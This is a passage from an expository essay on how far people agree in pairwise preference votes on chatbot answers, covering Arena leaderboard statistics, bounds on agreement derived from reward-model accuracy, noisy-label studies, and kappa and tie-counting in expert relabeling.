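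| Versions of one model | Two dated releases of GPT-4 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Different generations from one company | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. The 2025 results are in the same direction but less certain. Together, the three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004). But with a stricter minimum of 50 votes per pair, each multiplier's interval reaches or nearly reaches 1. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the multipliers from the older votes to the newer ones, predictions of the winners improved too little to rule out chance.

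Their explanation comes from the theory of choice. Two near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins fairly consistently. Unrelated models differ in many ways, so chance and taste play a larger part. Suppose a model's appeal in each battle is its score plus some random variation, which has a correlation of ρ between related models and zero between unrelated ones. Then k is about 1 / √(1 − ρ), and a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

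All this tests whether each model needs only one score. It doesn't measure agreement between voters, because every figure is a win rate, and win rates average over prompts and people. The 64.7% win rate for Llama 3 70B is consistent with any agreement rate from 54% to 100%. The correlation between relatives is no more informative. Two siblings might do well on the same prompts, or they might appeal to the same people, and Bakshi and colleagues say they can't fully separate these explanations.

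To examine the role of prompts more closely, the researchers used language models as judges. The judges chose among three answers to each prompt and saw the same answers several times, which provided real repeats. The researchers tested whether adding a near-copy of one model would take votes mostly from that model. It did when they pooled the choices over prompts, with a shift of 0.10 in the log-odds (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). Some of the pooled effect may therefore have come from the model and its near-copy being strong on the same prompts. The judges weren't human, so this may not hold for Arena's visitors, but it shows how pooling prompts can change a result.

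### Extra variation among the votes

Bakshi and colleagues also found that results varied more from one model pair to another than expected from the fitted scores if votes were independent. The variance was 1.71 times the expected amount in the older votes and 1.13 times in the newer ones.

Divided opinion alone can't cause this extra variation. With independent battles, the spread of results is the same whether or not people agree on each prompt, so the extra variation must have another source. Some people may have voted many times on the same models, or the models and visitors may have changed over time. Some pairs may also depart from the one-score rule in ways the multipliers don't account for.

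### Limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tests the one-score rule on loops of models. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. Xing removed ties and model pairs with few votes from 57,477 battles, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. He then split the log-odds into a part that a set of scores could reproduce and a remainder that no scores could. The remainder was 4.2% of the total (measured in squared log-odds), compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley-Terry was true. A remainder that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each model (p = 0.06).

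Xing's explanation is that people notice some differences more easily than others:

log-odds of choosing A = habit + attention × difference in value

Here, "difference in value" means the difference a voter would find after careful thought, and "habit" covers leanings such as a preference for a familiar format. If attention varies between pairs, one score per model can't fit the results, and the ranking can be wrong. Suppose A is the best of three models and C is the worst. If voters easily see that B is better than C but barely notice that A is better than either, the Bradley-Terry scores can put B first, even though most voters prefer A to B.

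A 50–50 split could mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few voters noticed, such as a factual error in the other. Two voters would agree half the time in both cases, but asking people to read more carefully would raise agreement only in the second.

The Arena results don't establish that limited attention causes the loops. Xing notes that pooling votes over prompts and people could also produce them, just as three people with different rankings can produce a majority cycle. Bakshi and colleagues also object that limited attention should make votes between models that are hard to tell apart closer to even, but votes between near-copies are more lopsided than their scores imply. I find this fairly persuasive, although the one difference between two almost identical answers might also be easier to spot.

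Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times on Arena would be harder to interpret, because people also need time to read the answers.

### Votes from the same person

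Grouping by voter can show whether someone votes unusually. Chiang and colleagues designed a test that treats a visitor's votes as interchangeable with past votes on the same model pairs. It puts the two models in a fixed order and codes a vote for the first as 0 and a vote for the second as 1. Each new vote gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + number of past votes)

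If 19 of 99 past votes favored the second model, another vote for it gets a p-value of 20/100, or 0.20. A vote for the first model gets a p-value of 1. The test then adds up −2 × log p over the visitor's votes and checks the total at five random points in the first 100 votes. It flags the visitor if the total is too high for the number of votes.

The paper evaluates the test on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the 25 anomalous users and one of the 25 ordinary users. The paper describes this as a true positive rate of about 90%, but the test caught only 52% of the anomalous users. The 90% figure roughly matches the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 of 14.

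That share depends on half the sample being anomalous. If only 1% of 1,000 users were anomalous, the same rates would flag about five of them along with about 40 ordinary users.

The test is also poorly suited to finding people who vote at random. Suppose all of a visitor's votes are on pairs like the one above. A visitor who always picks the less popular second model adds 3.2 to the total with each vote and crosses the stricter threshold after about 15 votes. A visitor who flips a coin adds only 1.6 on average and will almost never cross it, because the threshold is always more than 2 per vote. As the formula is written, the test would flag a sincere person with consistently unusual tastes more readily than a careless one. It could also flag someone with ordinary tastes who asks unusual questions, because it compares their votes with past votes on other people's prompts.

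Another approach is to work out each voter's ranking of the models and compare the rankings, as Zhao and colleagues suggested for finding careless voters. This assumes that each person ranks the models the same way whatever the prompt. It measures agreement about which models are better overall, which can be very different from agreement about answers. If two people each independently pick the better model's answer 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of pairs, but with enough votes they will end up with identical rankings. Two people who would agree on every pair of answers could also have opposite rankings because one asks for code and the other for poems.

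Most of Arena's early users cast too few votes for us to treat their similar votes as repeats. Those who cast enough are the site's heaviest users, who may not be typical.

### Votes in the same language

If two groups of voters usually prefer opposite models, that looks like persistent disagreement. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in 37,109 Arena votes from 2025 on 23 models. The data don't include voters' identities, so the researchers grouped votes by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese.

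The five model pairs that divided the languages most have reported reversal rates of 42% to 47%. Each rate matches the chance that two randomly chosen votes on the pair come from languages whose majorities favor opposite models, a chance that cannot exceed 50%. The rate does not depend on the size of each majority, so a pair with a 51–49 split in English and a 49–51 split in the other languages would have the same rate as one with splits of 90–10 and 10–90.

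The vote counts are also small. In the pair with the highest rate, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, most of the 54 votes on English prompts favored Opus. Gemini had the majority in the other three languages, but with only 17 votes in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. If Opus's true win rate were 55% in every language, this pattern would still appear about 3% of the time. The 23 models form 253 pairs, with an average of about ten Chinese votes each, so we should expect several such patterns by chance.

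A separate result is better evidence that some of the differences between languages are real. Khalaf and colleagues used 80% of the votes to choose the mixture of models that did best in its worst language. On the remaining 20%, this mixture had a higher win rate in its worst language than a mixture chosen from the pooled votes had in its own. Differences due purely to chance would have been little help in predicting new votes.

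Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate rankings for different languages, language families and tasks. They used about 89,000 votes on 52 models, from the same public release that Khalaf and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. Rankings by language had much larger gaps between the best and worst models than the overall ranking did, but rankings by task alone did not. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

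They conclude that the apparent noise in the overall ranking comes from mixing groups with consistent but conflicting opinions. This is probably partly right, but small groups can also produce large gaps by chance. Some of their rankings may be based on as few as 50 votes, which is fewer than the number of models. Such a ranking can fit its own votes closely without predicting new ones. Randomly formed groups had smaller gaps. If those groups were about as small as the language groups, this suggests that chance doesn't fully explain the gaps.

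Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of the votes that named a winner "cancel", meaning that an opposite vote on the same two models offsets them (their abstract says nearly two-thirds). If A beats B 70 times and loses 30 times, the 30 losses offset 30 of the wins, so 60% of the votes cancel. That would be true even if everyone agreed on every prompt. The 72% figure means only that the less successful model in a pair won 36% of the votes on average.

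### Different people or different prompts

Two groups that favor opposite models may have different tastes, or they may agree about every pair of answers but ask for different things, such as code and poems.

Prompts alone can make a large difference to a model's win rate. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons about programming games in Python but only 53% of those about movie recommendations. Another version of GPT-4 judged every comparison, so differences between judges couldn't explain the gap.

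The same problem arises with language. Someone who writes in Polish gets answers in Polish, and one model may write worse Polish than the other. English speakers who could read those answers might agree completely with the Polish-speaking voters.

Controlling for the prompt's topic would help, but broad topics still contain many different requests. A better test would have people from both groups judge the same answers. For example, researchers could recruit bilingual people to judge answers in both languages. If those who normally write in Polish and those who normally write in English made the same choices, the original difference would have come from the answers.

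Khalaf and colleagues also studied HUMAINE, a dataset that records voters' ethnicity and political affiliation, and again found groups that favored opposite models. These are groups of people rather than prompts, but unless they judged the same answers, differences in what they asked about could still explain some of the disagreement.

### Votes on the same prompt

Some visitors submit identical prompts, such as a greeting or a well-known riddle. Treating their votes as repeats holds the prompt constant, but the answers usually still differ. The site may pick different models for each visitor, and even the same model normally produces a new answer each time because it generates text partly at random.

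The share of matching votes is therefore still a lower limit on agreement. It should be closer to the true agreement than a limit calculated from all prompts together, because only the answers vary.

The same person may have submitted a prompt twice, in which case matching votes partly reflect self-consistency. Prompts that many people submit also aren't typical. A riddle with one right answer probably produces more agreement than a request for career advice. Including near-duplicates would give more votes to compare, but a small change in wording can change what makes an answer good. For example, "explain inflation" and "explain inflation to a child" call for different answers.

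Bakshi and colleagues removed duplicate prompts to check their results. The multipliers barely changed, at 1.37, 1.25 and 1.10. This shows that duplicates weren't responsible for the effect, but it doesn't estimate how often votes on duplicate prompts match.

A website could avoid most of these problems by saving the two answers to a prompt and showing them to the next person who submits the same prompt. The second vote would then be a true repeat label, though only for prompts that people repeat.

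### Splitting the votes in half

Split-half reliability is a common way to check a measurement without collecting more data. For Arena, researchers would randomly divide the votes into two halves, calculate each model's win rate in each half and correlate the two sets of results. The correlation can be high even when individual voters disagree, because each win rate is an average of many votes and can be stable across the halves. A high correlation can therefore be mistaken for agreement between voters.

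Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 100 votes per model in each half, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the expected correlation is:

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.80

With 10,000 votes per model in each half, the error falls to 0.5 points and the correlation rises to 0.998. The correlation rises only because the averages are more precise. Voters' preferences and the agreement rate are unchanged.

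Researchers often adjust the result, because a full dataset is more reliable than half of one. The Spearman-Brown formula turns a correlation of r between halves into an estimated reliability of 2r / (1 + r) for all the votes, so 0.80 becomes 0.89 in this example. That figure is still the reliability of the models' average win rates, not of a single vote.

Splitting the data by voter keeps all of one person's votes in the same half. Otherwise, a few very active people can make the halves look alike by contributing to both. Splitting by voter is therefore a fairer test of whether new voters would produce a similar ranking, but it still compares averages.

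Researchers could learn more about disagreement by splitting each person's votes in half and checking whether the person departs from the overall ranking in the same way in both halves, such as by favoring a particular company's models. If many people did, that would suggest that some disagreement is persistent. It could also mean that they keep asking the same kinds of questions. To check, researchers would need to compare votes on similar prompts, and few visitors have voted often enough for that.

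## What a predictor's accuracy implies about agreement

Grouping votes by model, task or language uses little of the information in each battle. A reward model can use the full text of the prompt and both answers, so its held-out accuracy, the share of labels it predicts correctly on pairs outside its training data, can give a tighter lower bound on agreement.

### From accuracy to a lower limit

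The derivation below doesn't come from a published paper. It needs only the definition of the agreement rate.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A program that picks A will match a random person's label 70% of the time. No program can do better on that pair, because its input doesn't identify who will supply the label. Held-out accuracy therefore can't exceed the average of m, the share of people on the majority side of each pair, apart from luck in a small test set.

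On each pair, the agreement rate is m² + (1 − m)², or 1 − 2m + 2m². This rises faster and faster as m increases. If two pairs both have 75% majorities, people agree 62.5% of the time. Raising one majority to 90% adds 19.5 points to agreement on that pair, but lowering the other to 60% takes away only 10.5. The average majority is still 75%, and average agreement is now 67%. For a given average majority, agreement is therefore lowest when every pair has the same majority. So for a predictor with accuracy a, above one half:

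agreement rate ≥ 1 − 2a + 2a²

The right-hand side equals 0.5 + 2 × (a − 0.5)². Because the gap between accuracy and 0.5 is squared, the limit stays low unless accuracy is high. For example, an accuracy of 60% implies only 52% agreement.

### SteamSHP

Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-XL* is a language model with three billion parameters that predicts which of two comments on a Reddit post people preferred. It was right on 72.8% of its test data, which implies an agreement rate of at least 60.4%.

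That 72.8% combines SHP with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared chatbot answers. Including HH-RLHF makes almost no difference, because the model was right on 73.1% of those pairs. Weighting the model's accuracy on each subreddit by the number of SHP test pairs gives about 72.7% for SHP alone and a limit of 60.3%. These figures cover only the 18,621 of 20,753 available examples that were short enough for the model.

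Stanford reports that a similar model trained on SHP alone has accuracies from 65% to 80% on individual subreddits. An accuracy of 65% implies an agreement rate of at least 54.5%, and 80% implies at least 68%. SteamSHP-XL was least accurate on baking (67.4%) and most accurate on legal advice (80.7%). People may agree more about legal advice, or good legal answers may be easier for a model to recognize.

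Pairs from the same post aren't independent, which also makes these accuracies less precise. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) sampled 5,000 comparisons from SHP's test data, which came from only 1,430 posts. SteamSHP-XL's accuracy would have a margin of error of 0.6 points if it were measured on 18,621 independent pairs, but 2.3 points with only 1,430 independent observations. At the bottom of the wider range, the limit would fall to about 58%.

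### Rerunning a Reddit thread

The limit describes how often a label would match a second, independent label from the same process. An SHP label is the outcome of a whole thread, so a second label would require rerunning the thread with new readers.

The rerun would also need new posting times. SHP never labels the earlier comment as preferred, so with the original times it could only produce the same label again or drop the pair. In the imagined rerun, the same comments are posted at new times, new readers vote on them, and SHP again keeps the pair only if the later comment scores higher.

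High agreement between such reruns needn't mean that readers share a preference. A predictor could be accurate by picking comments that refer to earlier answers. Those comments would also be posted later in a rerun, so SHP would label them as preferred again even if readers liked both comments in a pair equally.

The 60.4% also describes crowds, which can agree much more often than individuals. If readers split 53–47 on every pair, two crowds of 101 would agree about 60% of the time, but two individual readers only 50.2%.

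### Arena's own predictor

For Arena, each label is one person's choice, so the limit is closer to the agreement rate we want. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on held-out votes that named a winner. One was a private model that Arena had trained on more than five million preference pairs, and the other was a public model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The table applies the formula to the results.

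| Prompts | Arena's model: accuracy | Agreement at least | Public model: accuracy | Agreement at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 74.2% | 61.7% | 59.6% | 51.8% |
| Coding | 73.9% | 61.4% | 57.3% | 51.1% |
| Math | 87.5% | 78.1% | 70.8% | 58.7% |
| Other expert subjects | 71.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 54.8% |

The figure for math is high, as we would expect if people usually prefer a correct solution. But it comes from 120 pairs, so the accuracy has a margin of error of about six points, and the bottom of that range implies a limit of 70%. The everyday figure comes from 376 pairs, and the bottom of its range implies a limit of 58%. The researchers also used a language model to select prompts that clearly belonged to each category, so the samples are not typical of Arena's traffic, although the everyday requests probably come closest.

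*DualEval* also reports that its ranking method matched 68% to 81% of "arena comparisons". Those percentages can't go into the formula because the reward model picked the winners of those comparisons.

### When the limit fails

The formula works only if the predictor's training data excludes the test labels. A model that has memorized the labels could score 100% on pairs that divide people evenly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public model in the table was right on 70.6% of PPE Preference, an older set of Arena votes. Its accuracy on the everyday requests was much lower, at 59.6%, which may be because answers from newer chatbots are harder to tell apart or because people disagree about them more. But Liu and colleagues gathered their training data from over 40 public sources, and if those included some of the older votes, the 70.6% would be too high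 to use.

The formula also requires a predictor that doesn't use information about who voted. If voters form two equal camps, a predictor that knows each voter's camp can be right every time, even though two voters agree only half the time. The formula therefore doesn't apply to Cura, which predicts particular users' votes on Reddit posts, and the 70% limit it would give from Cura's 82% accuracy isn't valid. The simpler model ignored who was voting, so its 66% accuracy gives a usable limit of 55%, though only for that study's balanced test data.

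On Arena, prompts may partly reveal who is voting. If someone often asks for Polish legal advice and always prefers short answers, a reward model can learn that person's taste from some of their votes and apply it to the rest. The model's accuracy then partly reflects one person's consistency. Researchers could prevent this by putting all of a person's votes in either the training data or the test data. But the public data that Moondra and colleagues used don't identify voters, so outside researchers can't do this.

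Accuracy tends to be higher on SHP pairs with high score ratios, but the formula can't be applied to those pairs separately because the ratio comes from the same votes as the label. Suppose one comment would win 70% of reruns by a wide margin and narrowly lose the other 30%. Every high-ratio result would be a win for that comment, so a predictor could be right on all of them even though two reruns would agree only 58% of the time. The formula can be applied separately to each subreddit, because the subreddit is fixed before anyone votes, but this raises the limit for SHP by only about 0.2 points.

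Even where the limit holds, it measures agreement, not quality. If 70% of people pick the longer answer in every pair, a program that picks the answer with more words will be right 70% of the time. The implied 58% agreement between people is real, but it comes from a shared preference for longer answers.

### Why low accuracy sets no upper limit

Low accuracy can mean that people disagree or that the predictor is weak. In the table, one model's accuracy implies at least 61.7% agreement on votes about everyday requests, while the other's implies only 51.8%. Both were tested on the same votes, so the lower figure reflects only the weaker model. Results on PPE Preference also vary by model. Liu and colleagues list an older reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, at 59.2%, more than 11 points below their own.

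A predictor can do worse than chance. In *Open Rubric System* (2026), one reward model was right on 43.3% of what appear to be the Chinese-language votes in PPE Preference, while another was right on 69.4%. The first model's low accuracy doesn't show that Chinese speakers disagree about everything.

The agreement rate can't exceed the accuracy of the best possible predictor. One person's label can be used to predict another's, and that prediction is right as often as two people agree. The best possible predictor must be right at least that often. We don't know how accurate it is, but if SteamSHP-XL were the best possible predictor for its test data, the agreement rate would be between 60.4% and 72.8%.

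There is no good reason to think the larger SteamSHP model is close to the highest possible accuracy. It scores less than a percentage point above SteamSHP-Large, which reaches 72.0% at about a quarter of the size. That small gain is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the two models share a design and training data, and a different model might find patterns that both miss.

### Flipping labels on purpose

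Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tried to estimate how noisy the labels were in four preference datasets, including one of Arena votes, by adding more noise. They swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs and trained reward models on the altered data. Accuracy fell little until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, models trained on Arena votes kept 92% to 95% of their peak accuracy, while one model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 79%.

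This tolerance is possible because randomly flipping 30% of the labels shrinks a majority without reversing it. If 70% of people prefer A, its share falls to 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and if 90% prefer A, it falls to 66%. A model with enough data can still learn to pick A in both cases, so its tolerance of flips doesn't show whether people agreed in the first place.

Shen and colleagues also found that the models' confidence moved toward 50% as they flipped more labels. It moved faster for HH-RLHF and the Arena votes than for the other two datasets, and they suggest that HH-RLHF may have been noisier to begin with. That may be right, but random flips shrink every majority's lead by the same proportion, so in principle any difference between the datasets should already be visible in the models' confidence before flipping. They measured this confidence on a separate benchmark, so it may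 partly reflect how well each dataset prepared the models for other kinds of questions.

### Scoring labels with an ensemble

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to find individual labels that might be wrong. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was below zero for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected answer higher on average.

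Flipping the labels on the 20% of pairs with the weakest scores improved the accuracy of new reward models trained on them. GPT-4's labels also tended to match the ensemble's. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the strongest scores, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the weakest.

If every pair split people 75–25, a perfect predictor would disagree with a quarter of the labels even if every labeler had been careful and sincere, so the 25% doesn't estimate how many labels were mistakes. Flipping those labels would still help a new model learn the majority's choice, but it would also make a divided population look unanimous. The 25% also can't go into the accuracy formula, because the ten models had trained on the labels they were scoring.

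Later work has developed this approach mainly to clean training data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares several cleaning methods, and a voting method called VoteMaj-R usually led to the highest-scoring answers. But the scores came from other reward models, so they don't show whether the suspect labels were errors or minority opinions.

Liu and colleagues added human checks by having people verify an initial set of labels, using search engines for factual claims and running code through a language model. They used those labels to guide language models that labeled more pairs, then used reward models to decide which of the remaining pairs needed another look. They trained their final models on 26 million of 40 million pairs. The other 14 million don't measure disagreement either, because such a filter can drop a pair when the label is wrong, when people are divided, or when the filter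 is mistaken.

### Judges that predict the split

Instead of deciding which labels are wrong, a model can try to predict what share of people would choose each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to do this, including with just one label per pair. The judge states a probability q that someone will prefer the second answer. The label y is 1 if the person does and 0 if not, and the judge's reward is:

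reward = 1 − (q − y)²

If 70% of people prefer the second answer, a judge that predicts 100% earns an average reward of 0.70, and one that predicts 50% earns 0.75. Predicting 70% earns 0.79, the highest possible average, so the judge does best by predicting the actual share, which it is never given.

With a budget of 50,000 labels, training on one label for each of 50,000 prompts worked better than training on ten labels for each of 5,000. For Gemma-2-9B, the root-mean-square error in the predicted share was about 28 percentage points with single labels and 31 with ten. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities gave an error of about 29 points. An error of 28 points is large enough to turn an even split into a predicted 78–22 split.

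The people in this experiment were also simulated. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, supplied the labels while playing randomly chosen personas. The trained Gemma model matched 73% of human annotations in another dataset, but that figure measures how often it picks the right answer and doesn't show whether it can predict how many people would disagree.

Single labels from real people can still make such a judge useful, because its squared errors give another lower limit on agreement. If a share p of people prefer the second answer, the expected squared error is:

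average of (q − y)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Two people disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't be more than twice this error. Averaging over pairs gives:

agreement rate ≥ 1 − 2 × average squared error

This holds even if the judge's probabilities are poor, as long as it had no access to the test labels and the other conditions for the accuracy limit are met. A judge that always assigns a probability of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25 and gives the trivial limit of 50%. A judge that is right 72.8% of the time and always assigns 72.8% probability to its choice gives a limit of 60.4%, the same as the accuracy formula.

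The limit is higher when the judge's probabilities separate easy pairs from hard ones. If the judge is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 55.6% on the other half, and outputs those probabilities, its overall accuracy is still 72.8%, but the limit rises to 66.3%. Arena could calculate this limit from votes it already has by recording its reward model's probabilities on new battles.

Even a perfectly calibrated judge, whose stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, would give only a lower limit on agreement. Suppose everyone prefers the first joke in one pair and the second joke in another, but the judge can't detect what makes either joke funnier. It would give each joke a 50% chance of being preferred, and over many such pairs its probabilities would match the actual frequencies, even though people agree on every pair.

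## Checking a sample of votes by having experts relabel it

Researchers can get a second label on a battle by showing someone else the saved prompt and answers and asking which answer is better. They have done this with samples of votes from Chatbot Arena and several similar sites, usually asking experts for the second label.

The visitor wrote the prompt and knows what they wanted from it, while the expert reads a stranger's prompt, often with more knowledge of the subject and more time. Relabeling therefore measures agreement between a visitor and an expert, which could be higher or lower than agreement between two visitors. Having two experts label the same battle also shows how often experts agree with each other.

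### The 2024 check on Chatbot Arena

Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled battles from two pairings, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. All three models are now far behind the leaders. The researchers report a sample of 160 battles, and their percentages are consistent with 160 for each pairing. The experts, graduate students at UC Berkeley, saw the prompts and answers without the models' names. They checked facts with a search engine and spent an average of three to five minutes per battle.

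| Share of battles on which they agreed | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitor and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |

With 160 battles, each figure has a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points.

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They think the experts disagreed mostly because some prompts have no right answer. They report that agreement between experts was 5 to 10 points higher than agreement between visitors and experts, and attribute most of that gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

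The gap differs greatly between the two pairings. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors agreed with the experts 75% of the time on average, about 14 points less than the experts agreed with each other. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap was only one point, and visitors agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did. This could still fit the researchers' explanation, because a weaker model probably makes more factual errors for a casual reader to miss. But the evidence for widespread visitor error comes almost entirely from the Llama-2-13B pairing.

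### Mistakes and missing context

Visitors do make mistakes. Surge AI, a company that sells data labeling, describes a vote for an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan's area is about 64 square inches, and the rectangular pan's is 117. The visitor presumably wanted the correct size, so knowing why they asked didn't help them judge the answer.

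The company also says it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes, and it presents those votes as wrong. If every vote had named a winner, 48% agreement would be slightly worse than flipping a coin. The company doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew the original result or how it counted ties. It also sells labels, which compete with free voting. The cake pan is a useful example of an error, but the 52% is not a usable estimate of how common such errors are.

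In other battles, the visitor may know something that the expert doesn't. Suppose someone asks for a history of jazz because their ten-year-old has a school project. They may sensibly prefer a simple answer, while an expert who sees only the prompt, and so doesn't know the answer is for a child, reasonably chooses the more complete one.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test chatbots, offers some support for this explanation. On ordinary prompts, two human annotators agreed about the better answer 94% of the time. On personalized prompts, which include more requirements specific to one user, annotators appear to have agreed on only 58% of decisions that weren't ties. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the first is for overall preferences and the second is for separate qualities. Agreement on personalized prompts also varied widely. But the researchers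 also concluded that outsiders find personalized prompts harder to judge, partly because they may not share the user's preferences.

Experts may also agree with each other because they are similar people following the same instructions. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), visitors compared language models' animations of human figures. Two experts with research backgrounds in language models relabeled 150 of these comparisons. They agreed with visitors 84% to 89% of the time and with each other about 95% of the time. Missed factual errors probably don't explain the gap, since the animations contain no factual claims. The experts may have looked more carefully, or their shared background may have given them similar standards.

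### Chance agreement when one model usually wins

We would expect some of the raw agreement in Chatbot Arena from the models' win rates alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, but the result depends on how we code the votes. The calculations here use Chiang and colleagues' figures and assume nobody voted for a tie.

Visitors favored GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and expert 1 favored it in 89.4%. If we code each vote by the name of the winning model and the two sets of choices are otherwise unrelated, they will match this often:

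chance agreement = 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 0.746

The observed agreement was 0.728, which is slightly lower:

kappa = (0.728 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746) ≈ −0.07

We could instead code each vote as "left" or "right". If GPT-4-Turbo is equally likely to appear on either side, each labeler will pick the left answer about half the time, so chance agreement is 50%:

kappa = (0.728 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.46

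The same votes therefore show either no agreement beyond chance or a moderate amount. The table gives both versions for every comparison.

| | Kappa by model name | Kappa by screen side |
|---|---|---|
| **Against Llama-2-13B** | | |
| Visitor and expert 1 | −0.07 | 0.46 |
| Visitor and expert 2 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| **Against GPT-3.5-Turbo** | | |
| Visitor and expert 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
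| Visitor and expert 2 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

Coding the votes by model name accounts for both labelers usually preferring GPT-4-Turbo and tests whether they agree about the exceptions. In 160 battles, visitors would have picked Llama-2-13B 30 times and expert 1 would have picked it 17 times. Since they agreed on 72.8% of battles overall, they must have both picked it in only about two battles, compared with about three expected by chance. Expert 2 would have picked it 21 times, and the two experts must have both picked it in about 11 battles.

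Coding by screen side also gives labelers credit for agreeing that GPT-4-Turbo's answers are usually better. That seems fair for a blind vote, because labelers who can't see the names can favor GPT-4-Turbo consistently only if they notice something about its answers. The kappa by screen side is therefore the better measure of whether people respond to the answers in the same way. The kappa by model name is better for testing whether a vote carries any information about a particular prompt beyond which model is stronger overall.

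Kappa falls quickly when one label dominates. If two labelers agree on 80% of battles, kappa is 0.60 when each favors model A half the time, 0.38 when each favors it 80% of the time, and −0.11 when each favors it 90% of the time. Kappa also becomes less precise, because it depends on the few battles in which someone chose the weaker model. Two more shared votes for Llama-2-13B would have raised the −0.07 above zero.

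These kappas could also change if some of the votes were ties, and Chiang and colleagues don't say how they counted ties. The win rates against Llama-2-13B correspond to whole numbers of battles out of 160, but the agreement rates between visitors and experts do not, so they may have left some battles out of the agreement figures. If they counted ties as half a win, 81.2% isn't the share of visitors who chose GPT-4-Turbo, and the calculation by model name no longer works.

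The raw agreement rates are no easier to apply to current models. When one model is much better, people will agree fairly often just by recognizing the better model. The top two models on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard are so close that each should win about half their battles, and those win rates alone would produce only 50% agreement. For this pair, the two codings would give almost the same kappa, but we can't predict its value from the 2024 results.

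### How to count ties

A researcher can get very different agreement rates from the same votes by changing how ties count. Suppose a visitor and an expert each label the same 100 battles:

| | Expert picks A | Expert picks B | Expert says tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor picks A | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| Visitor picks B | 6 | 26 | 7 |
| Visitor says tie | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If we count a tie as a third answer, they agree on 28 + 26 + 10 = 64 battles, or 64%. If we drop every battle that either person called a tie, 67 battles remain and they agree on 54, or 81%. If we keep all the battles but give half a point whenever either person called a tie, agreement is 70.5%.

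Researchers use all three approaches. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares AI-written literature reviews, uses a form of the half-point rule to test automated judges. A judge gets half a point whenever the expert says "tie" or "both bad", whichever answer the judge picks. This pulls every score toward 50%, so a judge that matches 80% of the experts' clear choices would score 71% if 30% of the expert labels were neutral.

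Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, had three experts label 100 Chatbot Arena battles in which visitors asked about images. Visitors and experts agreed 72% of the time without ties and 56% with them. Experts agreed with one another 77% of the time without ties and 59% with them. The visitor-expert gap is therefore five percentage points without ties and three with them, smaller than the 14-point gap in the Llama-2-13B battles.

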